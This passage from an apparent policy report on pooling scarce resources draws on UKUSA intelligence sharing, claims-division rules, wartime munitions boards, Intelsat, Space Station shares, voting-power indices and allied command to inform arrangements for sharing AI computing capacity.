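| How and where it collected an intercept | Nothing | No notice needed |
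| Background material unrelated to foreign communications | Nothing, though the other side could ask | By declining the request |

The drafters deliberately set different rules for products and methods. Britain had to ask the Americans if it wanted to keep a class of decoded messages to itself, but to keep a new codebreaking method it only had to notify them and describe the method well enough "to convey its significance". Britain judged whether the description was good enough. The drafters may have allowed this because a method is worth more than any one message it decodes, and because it might also work against the partner's own ciphers. Both sides said they intended to keep exceptions to an absolute minimum, but they did not set a numerical limit or name anyone to judge compliance.

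The strict division of targets disappeared. From 1946 each side chose work suited to its own needs, and the two removed unwanted duplication by agreement as they went along. By 1955 they considered it "undesirable and impracticable", as a main principle, to give one side sole responsibility for a major task, according to an appendix in NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), a collection of papers on the agreement's revision. Some duplication is useful because a service that works on the same cipher as its partner keeps its skills and can compare what it receives with its own findings.

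The agreement also stopped either side from making unapproved deals with the other's individual agencies. During the war, the American army and navy had each built their own relationships with the British, as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* recounts. From 1946, each country had one board for signals intelligence, and neither board could make arrangements with an agency of the other country except through that country's board or with its approval. A junior agency therefore could not offer its foreign partner something its own government had decided to withhold.

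Under a separate rule, neither side could give intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it for profit unless the other consented in that particular case. Without this rule, an American firm bidding against a British one might have benefited from British intercepts.

The draft sets no penalty for a breach and provides for no court or arbitrator. Either side could end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, with no minimum period. In practice, then, each side had to rely on the threat of stopping future deliveries to make the other comply.

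### Officers in each other's buildings

Under the 1946 rules, each side kept a senior liaison official in the other's country, who handled all signals intelligence business there. Requests and the material that came back both went through him. Specialists could join the host's agencies if both boards agreed, but they too came under his control.

Liaison staff normally had unrestricted access to the parts of the host's agencies that produced signals intelligence. The rules excluded offices that kept general background files, and by 1956 the exception covered any part containing "unexchangeable information". The host also decided whom liaison staff could approach with questions.

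An officer placed this way is partly an inspector, because he sees which problems his hosts are working on and how many people they have assigned. The 1946 rules added regular reports, in which each side described its codebreaking tasks in detail, with the approximate number of staff on each and any change in effort. Each side also told the other which departments received the intelligence and roughly how many people were cleared to see it. But a liaison officer can inspect only what the host lets him see, and the host decides what counts as unexchangeable.

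### From supplier to receiver to a refused outsider

Under the third-party rule, which is part of originator control, the receiver may not pass material to outsiders without the supplier's consent. Intelligence agreements are rarely public, so few people outside government had seen the wording until campaigners obtained the 1961 General Security Agreement between Britain and the United States in a lawsuit. Its terms, set out in Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), require the receiver to protect the information about as well as the supplier does, to use it only for the purpose given, and to get the supplier's approval before releasing it to a third government.

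In an invented example, GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, intercepts a phone call about weapon parts going through a Danish port. It sends the NSA a report marked with its classification and code word. The NSA protects the report to the same standard as GCHQ and shows it only to cleared staff who need it for that work. The NSA may not use the report in a trade dispute with Britain, for example, because GCHQ supplied it for another purpose.

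The Danish service then asks the NSA what it knows about the shipping company. The NSA asks GCHQ for permission to share the report. GCHQ refuses, because the wording would show which telephone line it is tapping, and a Danish prosecutor might want to use the report in court. The NSA must now keep quiet, but it can ask GCHQ for a version that hides the source, and the two may agree on a vague warning to the port. Otherwise Denmark gets nothing, and it may never learn that the report exists or that anyone refused to share it.

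The draft UKUSA agreement went further than originator control by requiring both boards to approve before signals intelligence went to a third party, whichever side had collected it. If the NSA had intercepted the call, it would have needed British consent to give the result to Denmark. Once the two sides had agreed on an approach to a third party, the side making it could choose its own channels without disclosing them, but had to share the results.

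Both countries also promised not to tell any third party that the agreement existed. Australia's prime minister reportedly did not learn of it until 1973, although his country's codebreakers had worked under it for years.

The main public objection to the third-party rule is that this secrecy can extend to a government's own oversight bodies. Governments have treated these bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's consent to read what that agency sent. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, since foreign agencies are unlikely to agree. It suggests an explicit exception for oversight bodies in both countries. Unless such bodies can read the material, nobody independent can check whether the receiver kept to the agreed purpose. Agencies might respond to an exception by sharing less, since every additional reader adds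 to the risk of a leak, but a cleared committee of a close ally would add few readers to the many officials who already see the material.

Privacy International also accepts that control by the supplier can protect people. It cites the case of Maher Arar, whom the United States detained for 12 days after receiving inaccurate Canadian intelligence, and then sent to Syria, where he was tortured. The third-party rule alone would hardly have helped him, because the United States received the information directly from Canada. Canada would have needed to enforce a limit on how the United States used the information, but after sending it, Canada could rely only on a promise.

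Originator control also does not protect against theft. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that included some of GCHQ's. Britain lost secrets through an American failure, having had no say in hiring him.

### Tiers of partner

Britain and the United States signed UKUSA, and the other three members of the Five Eyes joined on different terms. The draft treated the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. They could take part if they accepted its rules on secrecy, outsiders and commercial use. The Americans could deal directly with Canada after hearing Britain's views, but needed British approval to deal with the other Dominions. The NSA dates the extension of the agreement to Canada to 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand to 1956.

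The Commonwealth partners had narrower access than the two signatories, Britain and the United States. In papers from the 1950s, the signatories agreed not to pass each other's intelligence to a Commonwealth partner without consent, except by standing arrangement. A partner could receive technical material only if the director of GCHQ or the NSA judged it relevant to the partner's tasks. The signals centre in Melbourne had British, Australian and New Zealand staff and took technical direction from GCHQ, which gave the NSA advance notice of new tasks. Exchanges between Melbourne and the NSA were to be complete in scope, but each could withhold material at its discretion in special circumstances. The NSA already had liaison officers in Melbourne, and the Australians were to send theirs to America when they could.

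Members of the inner group also have some protection from each other's spying. According to a leaked NSA document in The Guardian's *Collection, Processing and Dissemination of Allied Communications* (2013), Britain and the United States have a common understanding that neither will target the other's citizens, but each reserved the right to do so on its own when its national interest required it. Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described UKUSA in stronger terms, as a deal not to spy on one another.

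Countries in the next tier are called third parties and include Norway (from 1952), Denmark (from 1954) and West Germany (from 1955). They do not receive intelligence automatically. They typically supply intercepts to the NSA in exchange for surveillance technology and money. They are not exempt from spying either, and according to another document Snowden leaked, the NSA "can, and often do[es], target the signals" of most of them.

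Some third parties belong to larger groups with limited purposes. The Nine Eyes add Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway to the original five. The Fourteen Eyes, formally called SIGINT Seniors Europe, also include Germany, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. This larger group coordinates exchanges of military signals intelligence, and a coalition with apparently the same members shared signals intelligence on Afghanistan. A country can thus be a close partner on only one subject. This arrangement still causes resentment. According to a 2009 GCHQ document, the Germans were "a little grumpy" about not getting into the Nine Eyes.

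Intelligence services can share a great deal without full membership in an alliance, as France does with the Five Eyes. Its foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, began talks with the NSA and GCHQ on closer cooperation in November 2006, and signed a memorandum on data exchange with the NSA in 2011. Snowden's documents revealed Lustre, a secret signals intelligence agreement between France and the Five Eyes. French agencies reportedly gave the NSA more than 70 million metadata records (who contacted whom and when, without the content) between December 2012 and 8 January 2013.

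Handing over that much data did not make France a member of Five Eyes. President François Hollande said France was outside the framework and did not intend to join. A former senior American official said France could not join because it spied on the United States too aggressively. The full terms of Lustre are not public, so it is unclear what France received in return. The case suggests that the size of a partner's contribution does not by itself determine its tier. The core members and the newcomer also have to be willing to give up some freedom to spy on each other.

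### Why states share with partners who might cheat

A partner can cheat by leaking what it receives, using it against the supplier, sending back false reports or keeping its best material for itself. The simplest explanation for why allies share anyway is barter. Jennifer Sims, in *Foreign Intelligence Liaison* (2006), described liaison as a kind of subcontracted intelligence collection based on barter. If one side catches the other cheating, the exchange stops.

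Barter explains BRUSA well. Britain could read German machine ciphers, the United States was to concentrate on Japanese army and air traffic, and each needed intelligence from both. Barter also explains the arrangements with third parties, who trade intercepts for equipment and money. It explains the later Five Eyes less well, because New Zealand cannot supply as much as the NSA does and nobody keeps a strict account of who owes whom. The terms of a pure barter would also be hard to set, because the recipient cannot judge a secret before seeing it and has no need to give anything in return afterwards.

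James Igoe Walsh offered a second explanation in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010). When the temptation to cheat is too strong for barter to work, states can set up a hierarchy. The stronger state supplies more intelligence or money, and in return gets some control over the weaker state's intelligence work and the means to monitor and punish it. The weaker state gives up some independence in exchange for access it could not get on its own.

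Much in the declassified texts supports the view that the stronger ally keeps control. The Commonwealth partners gave formal assurances that they would follow the UKUSA rules, and Britain cooperated with them on that condition. The NSA had officers in Melbourne before Australia had officers at the NSA. More recently, the NSA paid GCHQ at least £100 million between 2010 and 2013, which gave the Americans further influence. But under the wartime agreements, the stronger ally was not always in charge. The British set the security rules for Enigma and decided what reached commanders, although the United States had the larger economy and army. The Americans led on Japanese naval codes. Control seems to have gone to whoever held the source, at least while the other side could not replace it.

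In its own history, the NSA attributes the partnership to "decades of trust and teamwork". An agency's praise for its allies is not strong evidence, but trust probably helps sustain the partnership, since the draft has so few means of enforcement. Trust is hard to separate from the other two explanations, because partners who have traded for eighty years and inspected each other's offices have good reason to trust each other. It is hard to say how much of that trust would remain if the trade and inspection stopped.

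None of these explanations deals fully with withholding. A receiver can sometimes detect a leak, because an enemy changes its ciphers or a report turns up in a newspaper. It can test a false report against other sources. But if a partner intercepts a message and keeps it, the receiver sees what it would have seen if the partner had intercepted nothing. The duty to give notice does not help, because a partner that wants to hide a message can also withhold the notice. A liaison officer might hear about the message from a colleague, but the host controls which rooms he enters. Hierarchy mainly helps the stronger state, which can inspect the weaker one much more than the reverse.

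The United States often blocked information from reaching Commonwealth countries despite the general promise to share it. Outsiders don't know how much Britain and the United States have kept from each other, and the two governments probably don't know either.

This objection is serious, but weaker than it first seems, because a receiver can benefit from incomplete sharing. Britain is better off with most of the NSA's output than with none, so it can rationally continue the arrangement even if it suspects gaps. But it cannot safely treat silence as proof that the Americans know nothing, or close its own service because the American one seems to duplicate it. The risk is greatest for a partner that has given up its own capacity, as Britain did at Kilindini, because it no longer has anything to check the shared intelligence against.

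In 1943, Major General George Strong of the US Army recommended BRUSA, an agreement that would give Americans access to British codebreaking, to his superiors. He noted that it would meet the immediate need for intelligence and also give Americans "the experience required for achieving independence in this field". Britain let the Americans learn even though its own position would weaken once they could read the German ciphers themselves.

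## Rules for dividing capacity and votes

Computing capacity is limited, so parties that share it need a rule for dividing it. Britain and the United States did not have to ration decoded messages, because Britain still had its own copy after sending one to Washington. Parties that run a sharing arrangement jointly also have to divide the votes, and they often tie a member's votes to how much it contributes or uses.

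Economists call the first task, dividing capacity, a claims problem. Several parties claim parts of something, their claims add up to more than there is, and a rule decides how much each party gets. Much of the theory concerns bankruptcy, where a creditor can usually support its claim with a contract, whereas a developer that asks for a share of someone else's processors may have only its own forecast as support.

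### One capacity and three claims

Suppose A, B and C share machines that can run 100 jobs at once. A asks to run 60 jobs, B 50 and C 30, which is 40 more than the machines can handle. A paid for 70 per cent of the machines, B for 20 per cent and C for 10 per cent.

Equal shares would give each party 33.3 places, but C asked for only 30, so C gets 30 and A and B get 35 each. If the parties divide in proportion to claims, each gets about 71 per cent of its request. If they divide in proportion to contribution, A is due 70 but asked for only 60, so A gets 60, and B and C split the remaining 40 two to one, as they did the cost. A less familiar rule makes the losses equal, so each party gets 13.3 places fewer than it asked for.

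| Rule | A (asks 60, paid 70%) | B (asks 50, paid 20%) | C (asks 30, paid 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, capped at the claim | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Proportion to claims | 42.9 | 35.7 | 21.4 |
| Equal losses | 46.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Proportion to contribution, capped at the claim | 60 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

Under assessed need, an assessor divides the places by judging what each party wants them for, without a formula. An assessor who found that all of C's jobs protect hospitals, while half of B's could wait a month, might award 45, 25 and 30. Another assessor might divide them differently, and the parties can't work out the result in advance.

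On the same facts, A's award ranges from 35 to 60 and C's from 13.3 to 30, depending on the rule. A and C will therefore probably disagree about which rule to use, while B has less at stake in the choice.

*Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) describes division in proportion to claims as the rule people use most in practice. The rule is appealing because everyone takes the same percentage cut. It also gives equal amounts to parties with equal claims, which *Historical claims problems* (2025) treats as the basic test of impartiality. Division by contribution deliberately allows parties with equal claims to receive different amounts.

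One compromise, from *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026), gives every party a fixed baseline, capped at its claim, and divides the rest in proportion to the unmet part of each claim. With a baseline of 20, the three parties would get 40, 35 and 25. A higher baseline moves the result from proportional towards equal shares, which gives negotiators a single number to bargain over.

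Division by contribution can't divide places among parties that contributed nothing. The example doesn't show this problem because all three parties contributed something. If Alder and Birch supplied all 100 places and asked for only 70, the rule couldn't divide the other 30 between two government agencies that had contributed nothing. The companies would need a second rule for parties that bring no capacity.

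### What each rule rewards, and how to game it

Under equal shares, a party can gain by splitting its claim. If A registered two subsidiaries that each asked for 30, the four claimants would get 25 places each, and A's two companies would hold 50 instead of 35. Equal losses can instead make it profitable to merge claims. B and C would get 60 places if they submitted a single request for 80, compared with a total of 53.3 if they applied separately. When places are divided in proportion to claims, neither splitting nor merging changes the total a group receives. O'Neill analysed this property in 1982, according to the survey of earlier results in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026).

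Dividing capacity in proportion to claims rewards exaggeration. If B asks for 80 instead of 50, its award rises from 35.7 to 47.1, while A falls to 35.3 and C to 17.6. A and C would then exaggerate too. Once all three ask for the full 100, each gets an equal share of 33.3, and all three forecasts are false. Zumer and colleagues report that Ashlagi and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2012. If claiming is free and all parties face the same upper limit, then under any rule that meets a few ordinary conditions they end up with equal shares, or with the limit if that is lower.

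One remedy is to make claims costly. In Zumer and colleagues' model, a party pays something for every unit it claims, and at least as much for a false unit as for a genuine one. The cost of a genuine unit is the trouble of proving it. The cost of a false unit includes the expected penalty. A party will report honestly if two conditions hold:

- Claiming one more genuine unit always brings in at least what it costs to prove.
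- Claiming one more false unit never brings in more than it costs.

Dividing capacity in proportion to claims does little to ensure honesty. In the example, B gains about 0.46 of a place by claiming one extra unit, but with other claims and capacities the gain can be close to zero or close to one. The rule therefore guarantees honesty only if proving a claim takes no resources and each false unit loses the claimant at least the value of a whole place.

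A better rule, TAL-1/N, belongs to a family that includes a method in the Talmud. With three parties and enough capacity, it guarantees each a third of its claim and otherwise makes losses as equal as possible. In the example, it gives the same awards as equal losses. Each extra unit a party claims then always brings it between a third and two-thirds of a place, so the parties report honestly if proving a unit costs at most a third of a place and lying about one costs at least two-thirds. Zumer and colleagues prove that no other rule in a very broad class keeps reports honest over a wider range of costs.

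The proof assumes that each party knows what it is entitled to, but a developer may not know how much computing it will need next month. Documenting its need in front of a rival can cost a company money and also shows the rival what the company is working on, so it might prefer to claim less.

Dividing by contribution gives the parties little reason to exaggerate their requests, but they then argue about what each contribution is worth. Cash is easy to compare, but a new data centre is much harder to compare with a batch of three-year-old chips or a trained model. If B persuades the others to count its contribution at twice the value, the awards become 58.3, 33.3 and 8.3. B gains nearly seven places, mostly from C.

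Under a rule that allocates by assessed need, a party gains by exaggerating the danger it faces, hiding its own capacity, or having friends among the assessors. Anthropic used this kind of rule to choose the members of Project Glasswing and assessed their need itself.

### Munitions assigned by strategic need

Britain and the United States divided weapons by assessed need for most of their war together. According to the US State Department's text of the *Joint Memorandum of the President and the Prime Minister* (1942), dated 14 January, the two countries agreed to treat all their munitions as a common pool and to share the fullest information about it. Munitions Assignments Boards in Washington and London would assign weapons to the two countries and their allies "in accordance with strategic needs". The boards would work under the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint committee of British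 and American service heads. Roosevelt and Churchill expected few disagreements and would settle any together.

According to *The Combined Boards*, a chapter of the British official history, three British and three American officers sat on the Washington Board, with Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins as chairman. It assigned American output, and the London Board assigned British output. Each of the about forty claimants was supposed to apply to only one board, so that it could not get two answers to the same request, but the boards did not enforce this rule strictly.

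A British request for American trucks went from the War Office in London to the British army's mission in Washington, then to the US War Department. A committee for that type of equipment considered it with the other bids, and the Board approved the result or arbitrated. In May 1942, the committee for ground equipment handled 449 American-made items. It reserved 228 for the American army and shared the other 221.

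The official history compares the procedure to an auction in which claimants bid with the strength of their need. Needs changed with the fighting, so for the first year or more a claimant had a firm assignment for only one month and a tentative one for the next two. This let the Boards redirect weapons quickly but made it hard for claimants to plan.

Britain suffered most from this. It had put about 30 per cent of its working-age adults into the armed forces, civil defence and munitions work, and relied on American factories for at least half its tanks and nearly all its transport aircraft, according to *Combination in Mid War, 1942*, another chapter of the official history. In late 1942 the government had to decide whether its last reserves of workers should become soldiers or make weapons, and the decision depended on American deliveries that Washington had not promised.

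The minister of production, Oliver Lyttelton, went to Washington that November to get promises. He came back with an assurance of 9,212 aircraft for 1943 and a plan to split American-built escort ships. The two sides later set the split at 1 for Britain to 1.37 for the United States. All these commitments stayed open to review. Roosevelt's assurance about cargo ships failed once it reached the departments that had to carry it out. The Boards also tried giving some claimants a fixed percentage of each block of output, but dropped the scheme within months because it was too complicated to run.

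Claimants exaggerated as well. In October 1942, Churchill pointed out to Roosevelt that the combined programme for 1943 included 87,000 tanks, enough for 200 armoured divisions with a full set of spares and far more than the Allies could use that year. It also included 22 billion rounds of ammunition, although the campaigns in the Middle East had so far used only 200 million. The Americans had partly encouraged this, since in 1941 the War Department had wanted large British orders to persuade industry to expand. Inflated claims can be useful while capacity can still grow, but once the factories are full they can divert steel from escort ships to surplus tanks.

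As a simple test of need, the War Department took back weapons that a claimant had not shipped within 45 days. This penalized countries that had asked for more than they could use, but also countries that were only short of ships. As supplies improved, the limit rose to 60 days, then 75, and then lapsed. An owner of computers could similarly take back processors that a party reserves and leaves idle, though the party could respond by running pointless jobs.

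The pool never covered all the Allies. The planners had meant to bring in the output of countries such as Canada and India by stages, according to The National Archives' *London Munitions Assignment Board*. Canada, the only other ally with a real surplus in 1942, asked for a seat on the Washington Board. The Board refused because seven men were already too many and other countries would want seats too. Canada then set up its own board and assigned its own weapons. The Soviet Union received fixed quantities ahead of everyone else and never explained its figures.

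Churchill later described the system as a wholehearted pooling of resources. The official history supports this only in part, since in the shortages of early 1942 the Americans tended to equip their own army first. It was still remarkable that Britain held half the service seats on the board assigning American weapons, but the system did not outlast the shortage. In 1945, *President Truman to Prime Minister Churchill* proposed abolishing the Washington Board because there were now more than enough munitions. The US State Department's *Memorandum for the President* includes a blunter reason. Britain was converting its arms factories to civilian production, while its officers on the Board could still object when the United States wanted to send American weapons to other countries.

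### Intelsat and shares tied to use

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, measured use instead of judging need. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its early history and recommends it as a model for an international AI project. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 under interim agreements. Members put up capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they got a say in running the system, a return on their capital and free access to its inventions and technical data.

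Votes on the governing committee followed each member's expected use, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent. Later members could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

A member that pays for each call has less reason to inflate its use than it would have to inflate a free request. But it can still gain from how the parties define use. The founders counted international calls and also domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. A member might also send traffic it doesn't need if the votes are worth more to it than the charges. A consortium that counted queries to an AI model would have both problems, and automated queries are much easier to generate than phone calls.

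COMSAT, a private company that Congress created in 1962, managed the satellites. Telephone companies and other carriers owned half its shares, the public owned the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. The other members therefore depended on a company from the largest member for the daily running of a system they partly owned.

They accepted this partly because Europe had no technology for a rival system, and partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the satellites, and COMSAT handed over management by 1979. The Americans had expected to lose influence, and were willing to accept that in exchange for control while the members were choosing the type of satellite.

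The permanent agreements also gave governments and their telecommunications companies separate roles. Governments sat in an Assembly of Parties, where each country had one vote. The companies or state agencies that invested in the satellites and used them, called signatories, had their own meeting. A Board of Governors, whose membership depended on shares, handled daily management. A small country had an equal voice on general policy but could not use it to delay the purchase of a satellite that others were paying for. This division suits any arrangement in which a government and a company from the same country want different things, as the White House and Anthropic did in 2026.

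Intelsat's rich members lost interest once they had alternatives. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to cut its prices. Because it had to charge all customers the same prices, the cuts also applied in poor countries, where it could have charged much more. The end of the Cold War also removed one of the main American reasons for supporting Intelsat. Its members privatised it in 2001.

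### Space Station shares and barter

The partners in the International Space Station based most of their shares on what each contributed, in agreements such as the 1998 *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* between NASA and the European Space Agency. The United States and Canada supply power and other services to all the partners except Russia, which mostly provides its own. The partners first set aside what the station needs for upkeep, then divide the rest.

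| Partner | Share of the pooled power and crew time | Share of its own laboratory space that it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 97.7% |
| Japan | 12.8% | 51% |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% |
| Canada | 2.3% | Has no laboratory; gets 2.3% of the other three partners' space |
| Russia | None; it keeps what it supplies | 100% |

The United States gets 46.7 per cent of each of the laboratories that Europe and Japan built, in return for supplying power and services and managing the whole programme. That is a large share to give up, but a laboratory in orbit is useless without electricity, and Europe and Japan had no other supplier on the station. Birch, with data centres but no good model to run on them, would depend on Alder in much the same way.

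The shares of crew time can be very small. With a crew of seven, Russia was to have the time of three people, and the other partners were to share the time of four. Europe's 8.3 per cent of that shared time would be at most a third of one astronaut's working time, and less after maintenance.

A partner can get more than its share by bartering with another partner or buying from it. Partners can also barter hardware, as when ESA agreed to supply two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, for NASA, with the details left to separate arrangements. Such trades let partners adjust a fixed share that no longer suits them without reopening the main agreement. In the example of the 100 places, A could let B use ten of A's 60 places at night in exchange for help from B's engineers, without involving C.

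Fixed shares also give partners little reason to exaggerate their requests. Each partner chooses its own users and submits a plan five years ahead. If the plan stays within its share and doesn't conflict with another partner's plan, it gets automatic approval. However, the shares don't respond to events. A partner with an urgent experiment has no right to more power and has to find someone willing to trade. That may be acceptable for research, but it would be a poor rule for hospitals whose software is under attack.

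### Votes are not power

A party's real influence depends on whether its votes can change a result, so a party that contributes half the machines may not have half the influence. The Banzhaf index measures this influence. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, who arrived at it later.

A winning coalition is any set of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

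Suppose four members share a data centre and vote in proportion to what they paid. W has 52 votes, X has 20, Y has 15 and Z has 13. If a proposal needs a simple majority, W can pass it alone, and the other three can't pass anything without W. Every winning coalition needs W and none needs any other member, so W has 100 per cent of the power with 52 per cent of the votes. The others have no formal influence, even though they paid for nearly half the data centre.

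If a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, there are six winning coalitions:

| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| W, X | 72 | W and X |
| W, Y | 67 | W and Y |
| W, X, Y | 87 | W |
| W, X, Z | 85 | W and X |
| W, Y, Z | 80 | W and Y |
| W, X, Y, Z | 100 | W |

W is decisive six times, X and Y twice each, and Z never. That makes ten decisive positions, so their shares of power are 60, 20, 20 and 0 per cent. W can still block everything but needs X or Y to pass anything. Y has as much power as X with three-quarters as many votes. Z's 13 votes can never change a result, because W and Z together have only 65.

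Small changes in the rules can matter more than large contributions. If the threshold were 65 per cent instead of two-thirds, W could pass a proposal with any one other member, and the index would be 70, 10, 10 and 10. If the threshold stayed at two-thirds and Y gave one vote to Z, so that each had 14, the index would be 50, 30, 10 and 10, and X would gain power from a transfer it had no part in. A member should therefore calculate its index before it accepts a number of votes, and again whenever someone joins or leaves.

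The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but in practice some are more likely to form than others. If X and W are rivals and never vote together, Y is much more powerful than its 20 per cent suggests. A related measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is based on every possible order in which members could join a coalition one by one. It measures how often each member's arrival turns the coalition into a winning one. With the two-thirds rule, the results are 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 and 0 per cent. Both measures give Z zero, but neither takes account of friendships, threats or side payments.

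Intelsat's founders seem to have understood thresholds well. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European votes too. If the Europeans, who had negotiated as a bloc, also voted as one, they and the Americans would each have had 50 per cent of the power, and the other three countries none. But on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then win with the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. If those three are counted as a second bloc, the index becomes 60 for the United States and 20 for each bloc. Lowering the threshold by four percentage points cut Europe's power by more than half, though Europe lost no votes. Intelsat's committee made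 most of its decisions unanimously, but members who know how a vote would go have good reason to settle without one.

The Space Station's main coordinating board doesn't weight votes. Each of the five partners has one representative, and they are supposed to decide by consensus, which would give every partner a veto. But if they can't agree in time, the chair, who is always from NASA, decides. NASA can therefore get its way on operational questions if it is willing to wait, as long as it respects the rights that the agreement guarantees to the other partners. Political questions go to consultation between the partners instead. A partner that objects to the chair's decision can also ask for such consultations, and until they finish, it doesn't have to carry out the decision on its own part of the station.

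## How coalitions combine one commander with national vetoes

Space Station partners can usually spend weeks consulting over a disputed decision without much harm, but an army with a gap in its line may have only hours. When several governments pool their forces, one commander has to be able to give orders that all the armies follow, or each army will look after its own sector. But governments answer to their own voters for casualties, and they have kept the final say over what their soldiers do even when they accepted a foreign commander.

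### Foch's command in 1918

In February 1918 the Allies on the Western Front tried to run a shared reserve by committee. The Supreme War Council, their joint political body, ordered the reserve and put four generals in charge of it, one each from France, Britain, Italy and the United States, with Ferdinand Foch of France as chairman. According to a memorandum in the Department of the Army's *United States Army in the World War, 1917-1919* (1948), the committee wanted about 30 divisions: 9 or 10 from the British army, 13 or 14 from the French and 7 from the Italian. The committee would decide where and when the divisions fought, but they would usually wait in their own army's zone, so the committee depended on the national commanders to hand them over.

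According to an editor's note in the *Diaries* of Charles Bean, the Australian war historian, attempts at a unified command failed mainly because the French and British commanders-in-chief resisted them, actively or passively. That resistance collapsed within days of the German breakthrough on 21 March.

*Abbeville Conference* describes how Foch received his powers in three steps. On 26 March, at Doullens, the British and French governments made him responsible for coordinating their armies. On 3 April, at Beauvais, they and the Americans gave him strategic direction of operations. On 14 April he became commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France.

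Foch's strategic direction meant deciding where the armies would attack or hold and where the reserves would go. Each national commander kept tactical direction of his own army, deciding how it fought once it was there. The Beauvais text, in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, also let a national commander appeal to his government if he thought Foch's instructions endangered his army. This right covered only danger to the army, but the commander himself judged the danger. If his government agreed with him, the text named nobody to settle the matter, so the governments would have had to negotiate.

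A month later, on 1 and 2 May, the Supreme War Council discussed how the arrangement would apply to Italy, according to Frazier, the American diplomat attached to the council. Prime Minister Vittorio Orlando favoured a supreme command in principle but thought the Beauvais agreement could be interpreted in two ways. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, pointed to the right of appeal and called it "a very important reservation". Orlando then accepted the Beauvais agreement for Italian troops fighting in France. For the Italian front, he accepted only coordination, the weaker Doullens formula, until French, British and American armies were fighting beside his own there. Foch had suggested this compromise.

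The Americans also limited foreign command of their troops. In 1917 their secretary of war told the French that General John Pershing, who commanded the American troops in France, could come under French orders only for operations. At a meeting in May 1918, the French and Italians appealed for American units to fill out their own armies, but Pershing still had discretion over where his men trained and served. He spoke emphatically for a supreme commander at the same meeting. He could consistently do so because letting Foch choose the battlefield did not require him to let another army absorb his soldiers.

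### The Combined Chiefs of Staff

Britain and the United States went further in the Second World War by creating a permanent committee above the commanders. Their leaders met in Washington from 24 December 1941, at the Arcadia conference, and agreed to put American, British, Dutch and Australian forces in Southeast Asia under a single command. Dwight Eisenhower, then a staff officer, drafted the directive, which had to list the commander's powers and the rights each nation kept. The National WWII Museum's *First Washington Conference* quotes a note in which he complained of "Talk-talk-talk".

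The commander also needed someone to report to. The British proposed a committee, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, to plan strategy worldwide and direct British and American forces. It first met on 23 January 1942 and also oversaw the Munitions Assignments Boards. A British mission in Washington spoke for the chiefs in London, and Field Marshal Sir John Dill represented Winston Churchill, according to the Marshall Foundation's *A "most valuable and lasting result"*.

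Authority now passed from Roosevelt and Churchill to the committee, and from the committee to a commander in each theatre of war. The two leaders kept the final decision on strategy. Neither side could outvote the other, however many officers it brought, so disagreements that the chiefs couldn't resolve went to the two leaders. The Dutch and Australians had troops under the first theatre commander but no seat on the committee.

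At the Arcadia conference, preparation mattered more than numbers. Churchill had met his chiefs almost daily for eighteen months, and they arrived with agreed proposals, while the Americans had no comparable organisation. The Marshall Foundation's *Arcadia* (2014) says this gave the British a decided advantage in the debates. A partner in a joint committee can lose influence because its own services haven't agreed on what they want.

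In a November 1943 memorandum in *Cairo Conferences (SEXTANT)*, the American chiefs divided the war against Germany into the Mediterranean, north-western Europe and the bombing of Germany, and argued that each needed unity of command. They also wanted one supreme commander over operations against Germany from both the Mediterranean and the Atlantic. The British refused, and the Mediterranean and north-western Europe kept separate commanders. When a change requires mutual agreement, either side can keep the existing arrangement by withholding consent.

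The committee depended on two governments that were fighting the same war and could refer disputes to two men in constant contact. The National WWII Museum's *Folding Up the Combined Chiefs of Staff* reports that when the war ended, leaders on both sides were unsure how to continue the alliance.

### NATO's conditional transfer of authority

NATO has 32 members, so it can't refer every dispute to two leaders. Barry's *Transforming NATO Command and Control for Future Missions* distinguishes the alliance's political side, where governments consult until they reach consensus, from the military command that carries out their decisions. A single government can stop the alliance from acting by objecting in the North Atlantic Council. Once the Council has approved an operation, each government decides what forces to lend and on what terms. Governments keep that choice even when an enemy attacks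 a member, because the treaty obliges each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

The alliance's current doctrine, NATO's *AJP-3*, calls the loan of a national force a conditional transfer of authority. The government places the force under the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR) and can limit what the force does, where and for how long. SACEUR delegates authority to the commanders below him, who can't pass on more than they received.

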